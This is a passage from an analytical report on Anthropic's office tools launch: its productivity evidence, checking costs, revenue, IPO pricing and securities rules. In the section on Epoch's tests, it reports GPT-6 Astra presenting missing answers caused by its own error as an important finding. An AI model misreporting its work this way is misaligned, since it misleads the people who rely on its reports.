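That average hides large differences. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the weekly reading time by department:

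- Marketing and communications: 12 hours
- Legal, policy and trust: 26 hours
- Finance and accounting: 43 hours
- Engineering and research: 424 hours

Engineers cannot read all of this output, because a week has only 168 hours, but they can rely partly on tests. Finance is harder, because 43 hours of reading is more than a normal working week and a wrong number in the accounts can do real harm. The estimate assumes that people read every word at 250 words a minute. Much of an agent's output describes its steps, and an accountant may need only the final table, though someone still has to decide what to skip.

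Employees have responded by managing the agents more systematically. They write standing instructions, have one agent review another, and build displays that track many agents at once. The researchers call this meta-work, and its share of sessions rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring. Time spent on meta-work counts as "assigning and checking" when calculating time saved, though a worker may not think to include it.

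The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, attributes part of the increase to the company's growth and its hiring in non-technical roles. But meeting time rose 16% even among technical staff who manage nobody, perhaps because people have more to decide when agents do the routine work. An assistant that takes notes in calls would be useful to a company like this, but it would not necessarily reduce the number of calls.

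### How far Anthropic resembles other companies

Anthropic sells Claude and published the study ten days before making its S-1 public. The researchers released charts and totals but no raw data, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. Some unflattering findings, such as the waiting agents and the output too large to read, make the study more believable than customer testimonials. Investors could still take these findings as signs of a very powerful product.

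Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the researchers' caution that "more code does not necessarily mean better code or business impact". They also note that employees did not adopt the tools at random. An engineer may start using agents just as a big project begins, and the project would raise output even without the agents.

Anthropic's staff are also unusual. They work alongside the people who build Claude, and one described an "eternal pressure" to use it for everything. An insurance company's claims department has neither those colleagues nor that pressure, and it probably has older software and stricter rules about data.

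Anthropic's hiring is another hint that Claude is less capable at office work than at coding. Juniors fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires but stayed at about a quarter of hires in non-technical departments. If Claude could do simple office tasks as dependably as simple programming, Anthropic might want fewer juniors in those departments too. But its sales, finance and recruiting teams were growing quickly and may have needed people at every level.

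For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic interviewed people at 58 other companies that use Claude. The paper reports few layoffs but less hiring, and finds that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. A company that only switches on Claude Sheets may therefore gain much less than one that also changes who prepares the budget and who checks it. Because the interviewees were all Claude customers describing their own experience, the interviews are better evidence of how companies use AI than of how much they gain from it.

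### Tests on professional work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test of six leading models at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Staff gave the models tasks from their own regular work in five categories, including graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results against the standards they apply to employees. A score of 100% means that a model could take over the task. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

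Hong and colleagues point out that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because the requirements they met may have been the easier ones. Epoch would have rejected each piece of work, or sent it back for revision, if an employee had submitted it. In one case, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low in a small experiment, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing, and a reader who saw only the write-up could easily have believed it.

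The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgment. Even with many examples of Epoch's charts, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered one. That fits the argument about checking, since people can't test whether a chart communicates well as quickly as they can test whether code runs.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the newly released Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for an employee. Fable 5.2 came out the day before the office tools, so it was the best model Anthropic could offer users of Sheets and Whiteboards at launch. However, Epoch is one small organisation with demanding research tasks, and drafting an agenda or making an expenses table may be far easier.

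Models can also become good enough at a task quickly. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from its October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate their charting. Office work may change in the same way, one small task at a time, well before a model can do anyone's whole job.

Other tests of professional work measure different things:

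- **GDPx** has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including finance and law, which the research firm SemiAnalysis developed with 14 specialist partners. GPT-6.2 Astra came first in November, according to Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They chose fields where the most capable models should be worth the most, and remark that many tasks already cannot justify the price of Fable 5.2. Tidying a project tracker is probably one of them.
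- **OSWorld 2.0** tests how well a model operates a computer. OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at roughly 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7% at 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is an AI company's result for its own model, and the times come from simulations, but the improvement from one model to the next is large.
- **A Scale AI benchmark** from June found that agents rarely met professional standards, as Dunham (2026), in *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, reported. It predates several of the models above.

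High test scores don't show that a model saves workers time. A model that fails one task in ten may be very useful if the failures are obvious, but hardly useful if the worker has to check every result for them.

### Trials with workers

A field trial avoids that problem by measuring what people get done. In the most reliable trials, researchers assign the AI tool at random, so that keen or skilled employees do not all end up in one group.

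The best-known result from an office setting concerns customer support. Smith (2026), in *AI at Work*, cites research published through the National Bureau of Economic Research in which an AI assistant raised productivity by nearly 14%, with larger gains for less experienced workers. The research, which first appeared in 2023, measured how many customer problems about 5,000 support agents solved per hour as their company introduced the tool in stages. Support work has something like a built-in test, because customers whose problems remain usually get in touch again. The assistant only suggested replies, so the study measured the effect of helping workers rather than delegating work to AI, and it used much weaker models than today's.

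Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) reports a far higher figure. The company had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The average was about 90 minutes, and Claude estimated that its help reduced the time by about 80%. For invoices, memos and similar documents, the estimated reduction was 87%.

But these estimates leave out any time people spent checking or correcting the work outside the conversation. Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks with recorded durations and found them only slightly less accurate than the developers' own, but it reported no such test for memos or budgets. Anthropic also lists results from earlier randomised trials, which found savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14% and, in some uses, a loss of time. It suggests that the trials may have found smaller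 savings because they counted the time spent checking and correcting, or used older models.

All of this evidence predates the November tools. To measure their effect, an employer could give Claude Sheets to half of its budget teams, chosen at random, and compare the total hours each team spends before finance accepts the budget. The hours would have to include corrections, which may explain the difference between the 80% and 14% figures.

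### When checking uses up the saving

The following illustration uses invented numbers to show how much checking a task can bear.

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. With Claude, the employee spends 5 minutes asking for it and then reviews the draft. Some drafts are so poor that the employee has to start again and do the whole task by hand. Let *r* be the review time in minutes and *f* the share of drafts that fail in this way. On average:

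*time with Claude = 5 + r + 60f*

*time saved = 60 − (5 + r + 60f) = 55 − r − 60f*

The saving is zero when *r* + 60*f* = 55. If no draft ever fails, the employee can spend up to 55 minutes on the review before Claude stops saving time. If the review takes 10 minutes, that point comes when three drafts in four fail. The table gives the minutes saved per task for some cases in between.

| Review time | No drafts fail | 25% fail | 50% fail |
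|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| 25 minutes | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| 40 minutes | 15 | 0 | −15 |

Claude can make frequent mistakes and still save time if the employee notices them quickly. Tests help programmers do this by keeping the review time, *r*, short. An 80% saving, as in Anthropic's estimate, would leave only 12 minutes for a task that used to take an hour. If asking Claude took 5 minutes, the employee would have 7 for the review and all the repairs, which seems plausible for a routine memo but not for a budget.

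A flawed draft is often still worth repairing. Suppose every draft needs some correction, as all the models' work did at Epoch. If the review takes 15 minutes and the repairs take 20, the task takes 40 minutes in total, and the employee still saves 20. So Epoch's staff could still save time even though no model met its standard, but they couldn't hand over the task without checking the result.

The illustration also assumes that the review catches every failure. Take the middle case in the table, with a 25-minute review, a 25% failure rate and 15 minutes saved. If one task in twenty also contains an error that slips through and later costs colleagues five hours, the average cost is:

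*5% × 300 minutes = 15 minutes per task*

The whole saving is gone. People also make mistakes when they work by hand, so only the additional errors should count. But those errors matter most where checking is hardest, and an employee who rushes the review to save time will miss more of them.

### Fortune's warning about "mayhem"

In Fortune's article on the launch, Forlini warned that the tools could create "mayhem" or use up tokens on material nobody needs. Readers can use Anthropic's own figures to judge the two worries separately.

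The tokens are fairly cheap. Each week, the finance department's agents produce enough text to take each person 43 hours to read. At 250 words a minute and 0.75 words per token, that is about 860,000 tokens per person. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*), so the text would cost about $34. The full bill would be higher, because the company also pays $8 per million input tokens, and agents may read far more than they write. Even so, a company could throw away most of the text and lose less money than it would by paying an accountant to read it for a day.

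This is also the best reply to Forlini. People have always made drafts they did not use, and when a draft costs a few cents, it can be sensible to ask for three versions of a plan and keep one. Programmers discard a lot of the code agents write for the same reason. Shared files may even reduce the disorder if a team edits one budget in Claude instead of emailing five copies.

The worry about mayhem is harder to dismiss because it concerns people's attention. An engineer at Anthropic compared the agents to children who announce that a juice box needs opening as urgently as they announce a bleeding finger. Hochstein explains that the agents don't know enough about what the engineer is doing to judge when to interrupt. Each person in a company of programmers at least deals mostly with agents they started themselves, but the November tools are for teams, so one employee can easily create work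 for the others.

Suppose a manager saves 30 minutes by using Claude to write a project plan. Because the text took so little effort, the plan is longer than it used to be, and each of eight colleagues needs five more minutes to read it. The manager can truthfully report that Claude saved half an hour, even though the colleagues spent an extra 40 minutes reading.

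## The launch as a revenue move before the share sale

Anthropic could benefit from the office tools in two ways. Customers might pay it more, which would take months and appear in its accounts. Investors might also expect higher revenue, which could raise its share price within days, before customers had bought any extra seats. Reporters often treated these as one motive, though either could happen without the other.

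### The case in Fortune and CHIP

Forlini called the products an important part of Anthropic's effort to broaden its base of paying customers and increase its revenue as the IPO approached. She wrote that if investors believed Claude could change other jobs as it had changed programming, the idea could "energize the IPO" and raise the share price.

The Polish magazine CHIP was more sceptical. In *Claude w biurze. Odpowiedź na potrzeby klientów czy próba podbicia wartości?*, Mielnik (2026) wrote that Anthropic wanted to earn money from more than programmers and was looking for value before its stock market debut. He asked whether the tools answered customers' needs or were an attempt to push up the company's value, but left the question open. Both could be true, since a company about to sell shares has more reason than usual to finish something its customers want.

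Anthropic had already told investors about its hopes for office work in its S-1, which cited the more than $40 trillion of economic value that knowledge workers generate each year. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, objected that this figure is not the same as the revenue available to companies that sell AI models. At the end of October, Anthropic's sales were running at about $81 billion a year, or 0.2% of the $40 trillion. The November tools gave its managers something to show investors who doubted it could increase its sales much further.

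### Growth, losses and commitments

Anthropic added its third-quarter results to the S-1 on 2 November. The table combines them with earlier figures from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). The first quarter's growth and loss are calculated from the totals for other periods.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Operating result |
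|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | About 132% | Loss of about $1.7 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | About 144% | Profit of $974 million |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | About 47% | Loss of $567 million |

No company can keep more than doubling its revenue every three months, so percentage growth was bound to slow. But the dollar increase also shrank, from $6.8 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third.

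Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed the slowdown mainly to the models. Users had disliked several versions of Opus, Anthropic's Fable model had raised concerns about data retention, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentioned claims that customers use less AI in the summer. If he is right about the models, a better model would help Anthropic's sales more than a spreadsheet would, and Anthropic released a better model the day before the office tools.

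Growth appeared to have steadied before the launch. Anthropic's run rate, or annualized revenue, rose from roughly $71 billion in late September to about $81 billion at the end of October, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*. At that pace, about 14% a month, the run rate would grow 48% in three months, almost the same as in the third quarter. None of October's increase came from Sheets or Whiteboards, which customers did not yet have.

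The operating loss had two main causes. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones, and recorded $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting adjustment. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and the notes rose in value as the company did. Selling office tools could not reduce this kind of loss.

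Anthropic's spending commitments are a better reason to look for new revenue. They total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of this is due within 12 months. That is slightly more than the $68 billion in revenue that four quarters like the third would bring in.

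In *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, Franzen (2026) highlights the company's warning that much of its revenue lacks long-term commitments, while its infrastructure contracts can oblige it to pay for years, even for capacity it does not use. An employer can cut its programmers' token bill in a week, but one that has bought a year of seats for its finance department and keeps its budgets in Claude is less likely to leave suddenly. Steadier revenue is probably the best business argument for the office tools, and it would apply without an IPO.

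### Which customers bring in the money

Anthropic's published split between usage charges and subscriptions does not separate coding revenue from office-work revenue, because a law firm may pay for Claude by use and a programmer may have a subscription. The S-1's spending figures for Enterprise users suggest that coding brings in more per person, but they do not give the total for either kind of work.

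Large customers matter a lot to Anthropic's revenue. Over twelve months, more than 1,900 customers brought in at least $1 million each. About 250 of them brought in at least $10 million each, or at least $2.5 billion in total. Sheets and Whiteboards are off by default on Enterprise plans, so the customers with the most to spend may be among the slowest to start using them.

Anthropic also reports a net revenue retention of about 900%. Companies usually calculate this by comparing what their customers from a year ago pay now with what those customers paid then. By that definition, Anthropic's earlier customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. Its total quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold over the same year. If the two figures cover comparable customers and periods, roughly three quarters of the revenue came from customers Anthropic already had a year earlier.

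The broader base of paying customers that Forlini describes is only part of the opportunity. Anthropic has grown mostly by getting existing customers to use Claude more. The office tools could continue that pattern even if no new companies sign up, because they come with plans these customers already have and programmers' colleagues in marketing or finance can use them.

Falling prices add to the pressure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. She suggests that competitors' price cuts may be one reason. When rivals sell tokens for less, Anthropic has more reason to sell a product that is harder to compare directly, such as a shared workspace for teams.

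### How tools at no extra charge can earn money

Anthropic included Sheets, Whiteboards and Data in its paid plans. For Meetings, Sugue sets out what customers pay during the beta:

| Use of Claude Meetings | Charge during the beta |
|---|---|
| Notes and transcripts | None |
| Written answers from the discussion | None |
| Answers that use a connected tool | Count against the customer's plan |
| Documents, whiteboards and other files made in a call | None through 10 February 2027 |

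In the customer event example, Claude would write the event plan, whiteboard and notes for free, but looking up last year's cost in a connected system would count against the user's subscription plan.

More seats are the most obvious source of income, because colleagues who have to edit a budget in Claude may need seats of their own. The employer then pays the ordinary price for seats it would not have bought without the spreadsheet.

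Anthropic can also earn more from people who already have access. As an invented example, suppose an employer has 1,000 office workers whose use costs $50 each a month, and the new tools raise that to $60. The employer would pay an extra $120,000 a year. If half of Anthropic's more than 11,900 large customers increased their spending by that amount, Anthropic would gain about $700 million a year.

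Fewer cancellations would help revenue, but the effect would be harder to see. An employer with 1,000 seats at $75 a month each pays $900,000 a year. If it stays because its meeting notes and project boards are in Claude, Anthropic keeps that money without reporting a new customer or sale.

However, more use does not always mean more profit. When someone on a fixed subscription asks for ten whiteboards instead of one, Anthropic pays for the extra computing but receives the same fee, unless the person reaches a limit and the employer buys more. According to Lorica, the company brought in $2.08 for every dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter. Free use brings in no revenue until it leads to a sale, and Anthropic was offering it while renting expensive computers at short notice.

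This also matters for Forlini's worry about tokens spent on material nobody uses. If the customer pays by use, Anthropic earns money even from a plan nobody reads, though the customer may use it less after checking the bill. During the free period for Meetings, Anthropic bears the cost.

### How many seats would make a difference

A calculation gives a sense of the scale. Four quarters like the third would bring in about $67.8 billion, so 1% of annual revenue is:

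*$16.956 billion × 4 × 1% ≈ $678 million*

To turn this into seats, we can divide it by what employers spend on each enterprise user who does not use Claude Code, since the office tools are for this kind of worker. That spending averages less than $75 a month, or $900 a year, according to the S-1 figure that Rijo reported.

*$678 million ÷ $900 ≈ 750,000 seats*

The average is below $75, so the true number would be higher, and the table shows how quickly it rises. Copilot's list price of $30 a month serves as a lower figure because an employer choosing between the two assistants might expect to pay about the same for either.

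| Payment per seat | Payment per year | New seats for 1% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $75 a month | $900 | 0.75 million |
| $50 a month | $600 | 1.1 million |
| $30 a month | $360 | 1.9 million |

The office tools add revenue only if they lead customers to buy extra seats. If a company was going to buy 500 seats for Claude Cowork anyway, Sheets adds no revenue, even if employees use it.

Microsoft doubled its paid Copilot seats in about six months, adding some 15 million, so a large supplier could find 750,000 office workers, though it would take time. Even then, the extra money would be hard to spot in Anthropic's accounts. The run rate rose by about $10 billion in October, so ordinary growth added $678 million every two or three days.

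An extra $678 million a year would not make up for falling prices either. It is about $170 million a quarter, and price cuts and discounts had just taken off $600 million between one quarter and the next. To change Anthropic's finances much, the tools would have to bring in several million seats or lead office workers to use far more tokens than they do now.

### The price range and two explanations for it

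On the day of the launch, Anthropic offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise up to $64.4 billion. At $78 a share, the company would be worth about $1.4 trillion, counting shares that employees and others can still receive through options and similar awards.

Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its last private funding round, according to Mielnik, so the range meant a large increase. But it was well below the $2 trillion that some news outlets had reported a few weeks earlier, and people who followed the offering disagreed about why.

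Several of Forlini's sources thought Anthropic had set the range low on purpose so it could beat expectations. Lior Prosor, managing partner of the venture fund Deep33, called it "a smart pricing strategy". Venture funds like his often make their money when the young technology companies they invest in go public, so he benefits from a lively market for technology shares whether or not his fund owns any of Anthropic.

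Inquisitr's *Anthropic targets up to $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026) quotes Ipek Ozkardeskaya, a senior analyst at Swissquote Bank, describing "a reassessment of Anthropic's value in a more challenging AI environment". She thought investors were no longer looking only at revenue growth, but also at the spending needed to sustain it.

The office tools matter differently under the two explanations. If Anthropic had deliberately set the share price low, it could expect the price to rise even without the tools. If investors were worried about costs, free tools would do little to reassure them unless they believed the tools would lead to steadier income later.

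### What the timing can show

The November tools launched too late to add to the revenue figures that investors had when they set the IPO price. The accounts in the amended S-1 ended on 30 September, and the latest run rate was for the end of October. The free period for files made in meetings also lasts until almost three months after the sale. The launch could therefore only have affected what investors expected.

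The date of the launch event is consistent with that aim, because Anthropic had known since October that the roadshow could begin the same day. The tools also look as if they were released to meet a deadline. Sheets launched with simple functions, and Meetings was still two days from its beta. Without a reason to hurry, Anthropic could have waited until Thursday and shown a product that customers could use.

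But companies often announce unfinished products at events, and moving a large event by two days is not easy. Anthropic had also been building towards these tools since it released Cowork in January, and a shared spreadsheet was the obvious next step after documents, slides and dashboards. Its engineers are unlikely to have begun the spreadsheet in the 15 days after the S-1 became public.

The longer history does not rule out the IPO as an influence. Anthropic submitted its confidential draft IPO filing on 1 June, and it may have put more effort into office products over the summer because it knew investors would ask about them. Cowork is better evidence against that idea, because it came out almost five months before the filing.

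The release of Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November further weakens the argument from timing. If a launch just before a roadshow suggests that a company wants to impress investors, the model fits that explanation better than the tools do, because a more capable model can increase revenue from coding, other companies' software and office work at once. Anthropic may have timed both releases for investors, or neither.

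There is a little evidence about what Anthropic's managers emphasised. Dina reported that Dario Amodei was pitching an "age of miracles", which promises much more than help with budgets. Office work could be at most a part of that pitch.

The timing is reasonable evidence that Anthropic was happy for investors to see the launch, but weak evidence that investors were the reason it built the tools.

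### What Anthropic could tell its customers

American law limits what a company may say while it is selling shares to the public for the first time. The Securities Act of 1933 is meant to make investors rely on the prospectus, the part of the registration statement that describes the company and the offering. The law defines an "offer" of shares broadly, so publicity that raises interest in the shares can count as one even if it does not mention a price. Lawyers call a breach of these rules gun-jumping.

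The restrictions change as the offering proceeds:

| Period | Dates for Anthropic | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the public filing | Until 26 October | Publish a short notice of the planned offering and sound out large professional investors |
| After filing, before the SEC declares the registration effective | 26 October to 18 November | Make spoken offers, and written ones through the prospectus and other regulated material, but complete no sales |
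| After the registration is effective | From 18 November | Sell the shares, with a final prospectus |

Anthropic's announcement in June was a short notice under Rule 135, which lets a company report that it plans an offering but allows very few details. Anthropic stated that it had not set the price or number of shares, and that the notice was not an offer to sell them.

A company can keep talking to its customers during these months. Rule 169 protects factual information about the business, including advertisements for its products, only if the company has regularly released the same type of information before, at similar times and in a similar form. The information must be intended for people such as customers and suppliers, not for people acting as investors. It must come from the employees who normally provide it, and it may not discuss the share offering.

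Anthropic could therefore tell customers what Sheets does, which plans include it and when Meetings would be ready. Ami Vora would have taken a risk if she had told the launch audience that the tools would add $5 billion to the next year's revenue. Rule 169 does not cover a forecast like that, and some listeners might have taken it as a reason to buy shares.

If a company breaks the rules on share offers, the SEC may make it delay the offering, and investors who bought after an unlawful offer have a year to demand their money back. With tens of billions of dollars at stake, Anthropic had good reason to keep its product event apart from its roadshow, and it announced the price range separately. At the event, Nicholas Lin called Sheets fairly basic, a description that was useful to customers and also legally cautious.

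The rule favors companies that carry on as usual. Anthropic was already releasing products every few days, so one more launch was easier to defend than it would have been for a company that had said nothing all year. But investors can read product announcements too, and following the rules does not show whether Anthropic hoped they would notice.

### The outcome of the share sale

Anthropic sold more shares than it had planned, at a higher price.

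| | Top of the range, 10 November | Final terms, 18 November |
|---|---|---|
| Price per share | $78 | $83 |
| Shares in the offering | 825 million | 980 million |
| Total raised | $64.4 billion | $81.3 billion |
| Valuation | About $1.4 trillion | About $1.5 trillion |

*Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (Associated Press, 2026) gives the final valuation. Most of the extra $17 billion came from the larger number of shares. At the original 825 million shares, the higher price would have added only about $4 billion.

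Anthropic raised about $79.4 billion in the share sale before the banks' fees, according to its pricing announcement. Existing shareholders received almost $2 billion for the roughly 23.6 million shares they sold. Anthropic also gave the banks 30 days to buy up to 147 million more shares, which would bring in up to another $12.2 billion at the offering price.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. They rose as much as 34% that day and closed at just over $97, about 17% above the offering price, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). The IPO was the largest on record. The main American stock indexes fell the same day to their lowest level in seven months because of worries about AI.

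The first-day rise supports the sources who thought the shares were cheap. Anthropic would have received at least $13 billion more if it had sold its shares at the closing price. Companies often accept such a gap because a first-day fall angers investors they may need again. But the gap also means that Anthropic raised less than it could have. If it had arranged a product launch to raise as much as possible, one might expect it to have priced the shares higher.

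### Why the share price cannot isolate the tools

Anthropic's shares had no market price on 10 November, so there is no return to measure before and after the announcement. This rules out the method used to separate Microsoft's fall that day from the wider market. The only prices are the range Anthropic published on the morning of the launch and the $83 it set eight days later.

Mowshowitz mentions one possible substitute, the prediction markets where people bet on Anthropic's value before the IPO. He saw a fall of about 4% there on news of the third-quarter revenue. A similar movement when the office tools came out would be hard to interpret, because Fortune reported the price range about an hour before Engadget's article on Sheets appeared, and any movement that day could easily have been a response to the range.

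Between the range and the final price, investors had plenty of other things to consider:

- **Anthropic's sales.** The company disclosed the $81 billion run rate in the same filing as the range.
- **The new model.** Buyers had more than a week to see what Fable 5.2 could do.
- **Large buyers.** Nolan reported that seven strategic partners, including Google and the chipmaker Nvidia, had agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting stock at the IPO price.
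- **Individual investors.** Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reported strong demand and an allocation of up to 20% of the shares for them.
- **The pace of AI research.** Anthropic warned in the new filing that AI might soon speed up its own development dramatically, which investors could take as a risk or as a promise.
- **Trouble elsewhere.** AI shares had just fallen sharply after the midterm elections, and Nvidia's board was investigating reports about its chief executive.

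Some of these would have raised the price and others would have lowered it. The tools may have raised it a little, or investors may have ignored them.

The final price was $9 above the middle of the range. To account for all of that, the tools would have had to persuade investors to expect about 12% more revenue, or some nine million extra seats at $75 a month. This assumes that investors value every dollar of revenue equally, so that an expected 1% increase in revenue adds about 1%, or around 80 cents, to the share price. Investors sometimes pay far more for a promising story than the likely revenue would justify, so the tools could have had a larger effect. But that effect would have had to come almost entirely from hopes for office work in general rather than from a beta spreadsheet.

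The share price since the first day is an even worse guide, because it also reflects later news about Anthropic, its rivals and the market.

Anthropic itself could learn more from its customer records by comparing spending at Enterprise organisations that turned on Sheets and Whiteboards with spending at similar ones that did not. This comparison could overstate the tools' effect, because the keenest customers will probably turn them on first and would have spent more anyway. If Anthropic delayed the tools for a random group of customers, it could measure how many seats and how much use the tools added, and how many cancellations they prevented.
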